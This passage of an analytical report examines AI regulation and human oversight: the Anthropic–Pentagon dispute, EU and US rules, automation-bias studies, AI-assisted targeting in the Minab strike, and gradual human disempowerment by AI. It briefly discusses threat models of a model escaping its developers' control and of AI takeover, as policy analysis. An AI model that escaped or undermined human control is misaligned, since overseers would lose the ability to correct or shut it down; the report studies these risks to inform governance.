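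Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He said AI is not yet reliable enough to kill without a human in ultimate control, an objection that better AI might remove. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", a problem that better AI would make worse. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either, but that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). By that account, the parties disagreed less about the two uses than about who has the authority to rule them out.

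In the ITIF poll, taken during the dispute, Americans were about as worried about government surveillance as about autonomous weapons. If alarm depended only on how vivid a harm is, mass surveillance should have worried them much less. Its harm is diffuse, since no single database search produces a victim whom a newspaper could photograph, and most of the people affected never find out. But the all-seeing state has long been familiar from novels and history, and a familiar story can evidently make a diffuse harm about as worrying as a vivid one.

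American law also doesn't fit the claim, because even with its gaps it restricted mass surveillance, the diffuse harm, more than autonomous weapons, the vivid one. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, described mass surveillance of Americans as already illegal. Autonomous weapons are legal. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei disputed how much the surveillance laws protect people, because agencies can buy records of their movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

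OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract on 27 February and said it contained the same protections, but many people were sceptical. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% overnight, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the affair showed that Congress needed to pass binding rules on AI in national security. The dispute then went to court, where the question was narrower.

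In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it bar the company's products from defence work. Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the designation because the government had relied on two separate legal rules. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the action to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

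On 25 September an appeals court in Washington decided the other case 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026), while Lin's ruling also remains in effect.

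On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 the court had overturned rulings that favoured the executive.

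The court's decision will not settle whether the US military may use autonomous weapons or search Americans' data in bulk. A victory for Anthropic would protect a supplier's freedom to refuse these uses, but another supplier could still agree to them. A company can also change its own policy without anyone's approval. The two limits were well known and popular, but the litigation has left them as terms in a contract that no longer exists.

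### European law on particular uses

Lawmakers can regulate diffuse harms without much public alarm, as European law shows. In 1978, France restricted court and administrative decisions based on automatic processing. A 1995 European Union (EU) directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain purely automated decisions, and the data protection regulation that replaced it includes a similar right. Lawyers and data protection officials developed these rules long before most people had an opinion about AI.

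The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is built mainly around lists of uses. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or reading employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). These bans have applied since February 2025. The Act classes a longer list of uses as "high-risk", including recruitment, eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, asylum applications and help for judges in applying the law. AI for these uses must, among other things, keep records and allow effective human oversight.

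Very few items on the high-risk list are vivid, so the list is poor evidence for the claim about vivid risks. Many of the items are bounded decisions about one person, which is good evidence that legislators find such decisions easier to regulate. Legislators can name "eligibility for benefits" in a law and make somebody responsible for it, but they would struggle to draft a clause against a ministry becoming too dependent on software.

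The rules have weaknesses in their exemptions and timing. An AI system on the high-risk list can be exempt from most of the duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. Such support may be harmless, but it may also shape the final decision. The main duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready and companies complained about the burden.

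The EU AI Act, Europe's main AI law, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the use of AI that people reject most strongly. This exclusion exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and governments wanted to keep it that way, not because public concern is low.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no special rules for them. Some governments wanted to cover them even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the strictest category, for models with "systemic risk", was added afterwards. ChatGPT's release was a kind of focusing event, although it was a product launch and not a disaster. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace binding duties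 with codes of conduct. Much of the detail still ended up in a voluntary code, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The code of practice names four risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That description includes a model that escapes its developers' control, though it hardly applies to an office where staff could switch the model off at any time but no longer dare to.

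### American rules: insurers, large accidents and superintelligence

Congress has passed no comparable law, so much of the activity is in the states. By March 2026, state legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that year, many to protect consumers and children, according to the Atlantic Council. Some of the firmest rules already in force concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified clinician to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, and AI may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials personally and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

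Insurance denials were among the first harms to get a strict rule, which the theories of alarm would not predict. It helped that reports of doctors spending only seconds on reviews made the harm easier to picture. It also helped that a group with money and organisation wanted the law, as Wilson's theory would predict. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill and had a direct interest in keeping medical judgements with doctors.

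Even these rules have limited reach. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and most Americans with insurance through a job are covered this way. The California law restricts only refusals, so an insurer may still let AI approve treatment. That is sensible if the aim is to protect patients, but automated approvals can also make an insurer dependent on the software.

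California has also regulated the developers of the most advanced models. A law in force since January 2026 requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a "single incident". The dangers it covers include a model evading its developer's control. An automated benefits system that shortened more than 50 lives over five years, in different towns, would not count. The "single incident" requirement shows how public alarm can shape a law's form, because it fits the kind of disaster that people imagine and excludes one that statisticians might find later.

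The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress twice rejected a pause on state laws, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter against one version. The president then pursued the policy by executive order in December 2025. An order can direct the government to challenge state laws in court, but it can't repeal them. AI companies would prefer one federal rule to 50 state ones, and many would be content with none. The rules on insurers and developers may therefore depend more on the courts and Congress than on their popularity.

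The boldest federal proposal addresses a broad, vivid risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects, as its headline indicates, that the precursor traits describe AI that already exists. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a priority for the new Congress.

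Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so the bill could draw on widespread public alarm. But its costs would fall on a few very rich companies, which the government regards as an advantage over China. Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes hearings likely. A law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

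### What alarm explains

The cases do not line up by vividness.

| Harm | Easy to picture? | Main rule aimed at it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that chooses its own targets | Yes | No treaty; US military policy | Approval by senior officials for many such weapons |
| AI that starts a nuclear war | Yes | US–China statement, 2024 | Human control, without enforcement |
| Model that escapes human control | Yes | EU AI Act; California law | Risk management and incident reports |
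| AI refusal of medical treatment | Somewhat | State insurance laws | A clinician must decide |
| AI assessment of benefit claims | Hardly | EU AI Act | Human oversight and records, once the duties apply |
| Slow dependence of institutions on AI | No | None specifically | – |

Public alarm does not determine which risks get the strictest rules. The only rule that requires a human decision in every case covers medical refusals, which are not at the top of the table, where the most alarming risks appear. Whether a decision is bounded predicts domestic rules better than whether it is vivid, because a legislature can define a bounded decision and say who must make it. Internationally, neither quality is enough to produce binding rules if the states that would have to obey them can refuse.

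Public alarm explains more about which risks governments discuss. Autonomous weapons have had 13 years of diplomatic attention, far more than AI in welfare offices, and Congress has a bill on superintelligence. Alarm may also explain why so many rules require a human decision or aim to limit a single disaster, since such rules address the fears people express. But lawyers also like these rules because they are easy to write and enforce.

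Public alarm sometimes decides outcomes when local officials have the power to block what residents oppose. The Atlantic Council cites a study that found local opposition had blocked 20 American data centre projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. A data centre needs permits from a town or county, and residents who dislike the noise or fear higher electricity bills can vote out the officials who grant them. The same residents may be just as hostile to autonomous weapons, but their local officials have no power to block those.

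### Harms that fall between the rules

AI that draws up lists of bombing targets for a human to approve has largely escaped specific regulation. Because a human approves the targets, such a system falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and so outside the UN talks. The EU AI Act exempts it as a military system. The general law of war still applies, but it sets no minimum time for an officer to review each name. Respondents in the nine-country study found this use quite acceptable, so it is one of the better examples for the claim that risks people don't dread go unregulated.

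Slow dependence also falls outside the rules because most of them apply to one system at a time. Suppose an agency buys ten AI tools, each with proper records and a trained supervisor. All ten could comply with the law while the agency stopped hiring people who can do the underlying work. The EU AI Act requires supervisors of high-risk systems to be competent, but it sets no minimum for the number of staff who can do the work without those systems. Rules against this harm also lack an obvious sponsor like California's doctors. Public-sector unions are the most likely candidate, though ministers could dismiss their warnings as an attempt to protect jobs.

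Dependence can be regulated, as the EU already does for banks. Since January 2025, its digital resilience rules have required financial firms to have a plan for moving outside technology services that support critical functions to another supplier or back in-house. Financial regulators wanted this because a failure at one large supplier could hit many banks at once, and there was hardly any public demand for it. The rules don't require banks to keep people who could do the work without software, and they don't apply to ministries or armies. A similar duty for public agencies would at least force them to find out which AI systems they could no longer do without.

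## Does requiring a human decision keep humans in control?

A rule that a human must approve each decision doesn't determine how much that person's judgement affects the outcome. Suppose an officer approves air strikes from a list drawn up by software. The officer can reject any target on the list but can't add one that the software overlooked, and sees only the evidence attached to each entry. In an eight-hour shift, the officer has 24 minutes per target if there are 20 targets, but only one minute if there are 480. Both workloads comply with the rule, but with one minute per target the officer can do little except trust the list.

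People who rely on a machine may also get worse at the work they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Patients were not assigned at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. If skills do fade that fast, human reviewers will be less prepared to step in when the machine fails.

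The person who approved the decision still gets the blame. Sparrow worried that nobody could answer for a machine's mistakes. Requiring approval makes someone answerable, but that person may have had no real chance of noticing the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Whoever chose the software, the workload and the deadline may be blamed less.

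### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put a real targeting staff under this kind of pressure. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

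Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said AI had helped cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. Some of that speed doesn't threaten human control. Warnings that once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now take two or three seconds, which gives the crew more time to think.

Speed is more of a problem when it increases the number of decisions. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long people spent on each, because many worked in parallel and much of the list predated the war. A hundred reviewers working around the clock, for example, would have had almost two and a half hours per target. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described the time available for review as "exceedingly small" but gave no figure. The pace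 of the strikes is a reason to suspect that reviews were hasty, but we don't know how long they took.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without providing evidence. Several news organisations, citing American officials, have since reported that the United States was responsible. The death toll is less certain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

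There is also broad agreement that the intelligence was out of date. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once stood inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed the changes years before the strike, but the note was in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

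That account of the analyst comes from reporting on an unreleased Pentagon review, including a Bloomberg investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells Bloomberg's investigation, but its headline overstates AI's role. The officials Bloomberg interviewed said overreliance on AI was one contributing factor, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike.

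### What is disputed

The main dispute is over how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they thought the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. Human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the day or two before the attack.

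Bloomberg later reported that Maven played a larger role. Staff had used it to cut the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes. Some at CENTCOM reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

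These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. If people had wrongly recorded the site as military years earlier, Maven could have recommended it by correctly processing their data. People would then have made the original mistake, and the software would have carried it into the attack plan before anyone checked it. This explanation is plausible, but the public evidence can't confirm it.

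Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. This suggests that the check some staff had expected was technically possible. Adding it isn't an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as designed.

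Accounts of the role of Anthropic's model, Claude, also conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Albergotti said it scans and summarises documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

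The Pentagon's findings on the Minab school strike might help answer this question, but they were still unpublished on 26 November. Investigators submitted them to CENTCOM in April, and an official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*).

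The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Nothing in the public record suggests otherwise. If he is right, the strike met the requirement for a human decision that 79% of Americans supported in the ITIF poll, but this did not protect the school. To recognize the school, the person who approved the target would have needed the analyst's note, a recent photograph or a colleague whose job was to look for schools.

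Slower, more traditional targeting might not have saved the school either, because the error was years old. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed it, and software can run such a search for every target on a list. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that checking the results afterwards matters most. On this view, using AI could make an army safer if the army learns from its mistakes, but otherwise it will repeat them faster.

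### Four minutes on the USS Vincennes

Armed forces had trouble controlling automated weapons long before large language models existed. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, which track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 of these systems and several disasters, including the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988.

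The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the radar at 10:47. The captain decided to fire at 10:51, and all 290 people on board died. Before the captain decided, the ship's Aegis combat system had changed the airliner's tracking number and given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, and the captain did not know about the change. The crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the system showed it climbing, and a senior officer who could have checked the display did not do so.

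The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis had performed as designed. Because its altitude reading was correct, some experts cite the case as an example of too little trust in a machine. Bode and Watts think that blaming the crew is too simple, because inexperienced people had a few minutes to interpret a large amount of data from the system. Both readings imply that formal authority was not enough, since the captain had complete authority over whether to fire but was wrong about what he was firing at.

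Bode and Watts conclude from their catalogue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling air defence systems to passively supervising them. Their remaining job was small but nearly impossible, because they had to spot a rare error within seconds in a process they no longer carried out. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces came to accept this amount of human control without ever announcing it as a policy.

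The argument builds on *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018), which proposed that standards of acceptable conduct can emerge from what armed forces do as well as from what governments negotiate. Diplomats in Geneva spent years discussing future weapons but paid little attention to air defence, because governments assumed that strict limits already kept it under control. If Bode and Watts are right, a treaty could require "meaningful" human control and still leave armed forces free to interpret the word as they already do.

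The researchers' evidence is stronger on the disasters than on the unspoken standard, which is hard to document. They picked famous failures, which can show how control breaks down but not how often. They also support a treaty. But whether or not their whole theory is right, the cases show that operators had little time and a poor view of the situation when using weapons that governments regarded as unproblematic.

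A stronger objection is that requiring human approval can make a defence worse. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of ships' self-defence systems, which must react faster than a person can. A sailor who had to approve every shot at an incoming missile might be too slow to stop it. People can still decide when to switch on automatic mode and where to allow it. Bode and Watts consider these earlier decisions too weak and regard control at the moment of use as decisive. Their standard would rule out some defences that work, so a government adopting it would have to accept some risk to its own crews.

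### Human oversight in government offices

Civilian laws rely on human review even more openly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that call for such review. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

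The first kind of policy is easy to satisfy, because a decision is no longer "solely" automated once an official has to click on it. The second lets officials disagree but doesn't ensure they have the time or knowledge to do so. Only the last addresses the quality of the review, and an agency can interpret "meaningful" loosely. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

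Rules that require a human decision also provide someone to blame. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a security video. Officers were supposed to treat a match only as a lead, so the police chief could blame sloppy detective work. That criticism was fair, but it drew attention away from the department's decision to use software that made such mistakes likely.

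From 2014, Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer calculated each person's profile from 24 pieces of information, and a clerk could change it. Clerks did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and tended to regard the computer as objective.

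A low rate of changes doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the computer might usually be right, but it limits how many errors they can have corrected. If the computer was wrong in 5% of cases, clerks who changed fewer than 1% corrected at most a fifth of its errors. The scheme ended because of a legal defect, and the clerks' power to overrule the computer played no part. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme because the government had specified the data the scheme used in a regulation instead of a law, and the government abandoned profiling the next year.

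### Experiments on automation bias

In experiments, researchers know when the machine is wrong, so they can measure what the Polish figures only suggest. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

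| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. An institution could lose this expertise if its staff stop practising. But even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong, so employing experts is not enough.

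Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed an AI course diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

Both experiments concern medicine, and results from government are more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human.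 The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud.

This result is consistent with the medical ones, because people may follow bad advice from an algorithm just as often as they follow it from a person. If so, the problem has less to do with special faith in machines than with a general difficulty in rejecting advice without better information. But an algorithm can give the same bad advice to every office on the same day.

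Adding a person can even lower accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the human was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. So as AI improves, human approval will become harder to justify as a way to prevent errors. People who want human approval because they think only a human has the right to decide, as many did in CIP's ninth survey round, could still accept lower accuracy, but they should know about it when they choose.

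### When a person did catch the error

The frigate USS Sides was near the Vincennes in 1988 and had the same radar data. Its captain did not order an attack, because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". He held back before he could be sure it was civilian, since his specialists identified the airliner's civilian signal only at about the moment the Vincennes fired. He had no more time than the Vincennes's captain, but he understood the situation better and was willing to wait.

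Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had a similar role in 1983, when an early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. He judged the alarm false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) mentions him in a warning against relying on human overseers for complex systems. One officer's good judgement is a poor basis for a safety policy, but the case shows that useful oversight requires an independent reason to doubt the machine, such as Petrov's expectation about the size of a real attack.

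The best civilian evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A computer gives each report a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could form their own view of the risk.

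People who review an algorithm's decisions need the authority to overrule it as much as they need information. According to a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep older patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. The company said the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage. But an employee who risks discipline for departing from a guide has little freedom to correct it, however well they know the patient's case. Allegheny's staff needed permission to depart from some scores, but they could get it.

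Bode and Watts propose similar conditions for weapons. Operators must understand the system and its weaknesses, know enough about the actual situation, and be able to question the machine's choice and stop an attack. A legislature could turn these conditions into requirements that an inspector can check, such as a maximum number of cases per shift, access to the original evidence and protection for staff who say no.

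Green would go further and reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. Gathering such evidence need not be expensive. Airport security has long inserted images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a benefits office could similarly plant known errors among its algorithm's recommendations. If staff caught only 20 of 100 planted errors, the office would know that its oversight was missing most of them.

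## Could many accepted delegations add up to a loss of oversight?

An office can plant errors to test whether its staff still catch one AI system's mistakes, but the combined effect of handing over one task after another is harder to notice. Managers usually judge each handover by its own benefit, such as a shorter queue or a lower wage bill. But each handover also makes it slightly harder to change course later, which affects the whole institution, its future managers and the public. People could reasonably accept every handover and still end up with an overall arrangement they would have rejected.

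The economist Alfred Kahn described this kind of problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). In the 1950s, the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers was a slow and uncomfortable passenger train. People went by car, bus or plane when they could, so the railway earned too little and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

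Kahn argued that many small choices can lead to a large outcome that the people who made them might have voted against. People who drove to Ithaca on sunny days, for example, helped close the railway without meaning to. Kahn suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year in prepaid tickets to keep the line. He thought they would have pledged more than they actually spent on fares, but they had no way to make that choice in the market.

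Polls on AI show a similar gap. In Pew's survey, most Americans accepted some role for AI in finding benefit fraud, but most also wanted it to play no role in governing the country. A government could automate a great deal, one popular use at a time, without asking the public whether it wants that much automation overall. Ithaca's travellers at least made the small decisions themselves, whereas officials make most decisions about AI in government for the public.

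### An agency that automates one task a year

An example with invented figures shows how delegations can become harder to reverse as they add up. An agency has 100 clerks, ten for each of ten tasks. Every year it gives one task to AI and dismisses ten clerks, which adds $1 million to its annual savings. If it wants the work back, it has to train new clerks. It can spare one clerk in five as a teacher, and each teacher can train two newcomers a year, who can then teach others. The number of trained clerks can therefore grow by 40% a year.

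| Tasks handed over | Clerks left | Saving per year | Time needed to take all the work back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | $1 million | 3 months |
| 3 | 70 | $3 million | 1 year |
| 5 | 50 | $5 million | 2 years |
| 7 | 30 | $7 million | 3½ years |
| 9 | 10 | $9 million | 7 years |
| 10 | 0 | $10 million | Nobody left to teach |

Each step saves the same amount, so a manager who considers only this year's proposal has the same reason to approve it every time. But the first step adds three months to the time the agency would need to recover, and the ninth adds about two years. After the tenth, the agency can't recover without outside help.

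A real agency could hire experienced people from elsewhere, but only if other agencies still employed them. So a choice that is safe for one agency may be unsafe if every agency makes it. The example also relies on the generous assumption that a clerk who knows one task can teach the other nine.

Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation is no less able to live by their own values. The agency could likewise switch AI suppliers without bringing back its clerks, but it would need people who know the work to judge whether the new system decides cases properly.

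*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence in governments that use AI able to do most of what people can. In its account, institutions cut back human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive compared with the AI. People then lose the ability to do the work and to challenge the AI's decisions, which makes the change permanent. The sequence is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence. If an agency paid a few clerks to keep practising the work, for example, it would retain the ability to challenge the AI's decisions.

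### Why institutions have needed people

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis applies similar reasoning to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments broadly give people much of what they want, despite many failures. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, buying, striking and protesting. But the institutions also serve people because they depend on them, and this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

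In the economy, companies need workers, and wages turn those workers into customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, so companies have a strong reason to produce what ordinary people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, but AI could do the rest too. If it did so more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected to disappear, so companies would have more need to replace them with AI.

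Governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often give them less say. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble these oil states. Human police officers also sometimes refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which its automated police would be unable to do.

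The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. Strong institutions can evidently survive when a government needs its citizens' money less. But Norway's government still needs its citizens' labour, so it has not faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Their account of culture is the most speculative. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could write and spread such ideas without depending on human followers. They could also test many versions of a message to find the ones people resist least.

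These areas of life may fail to correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, this would replace lost wages but make citizens more dependent on the state while the state came to depend less on them. Companies could also spend their profits on influencing laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to protect the arrangements that made them rich.

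Oversight could be lost this way even if no AI system seeks power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI outcompetes human traders, so its rivals buy similar systems. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. This resembles the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues expect in government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise predicts that companies will replace human managers because keeping them would mean falling behind, and "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority".

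People could lose most of their influence and still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Elections could continue while this happens. By the paper's standard, the agency in the example has a serious problem after nine years, but not yet a permanent one.

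Others had already described slow catastrophes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning would help society get "what we can measure", which may differ from what people want. A city might reduce reported crime, for instance, without making anyone safer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms like manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't require such an event, because people could lose their influence while society kept functioning.

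### Owners, voters and honest AI

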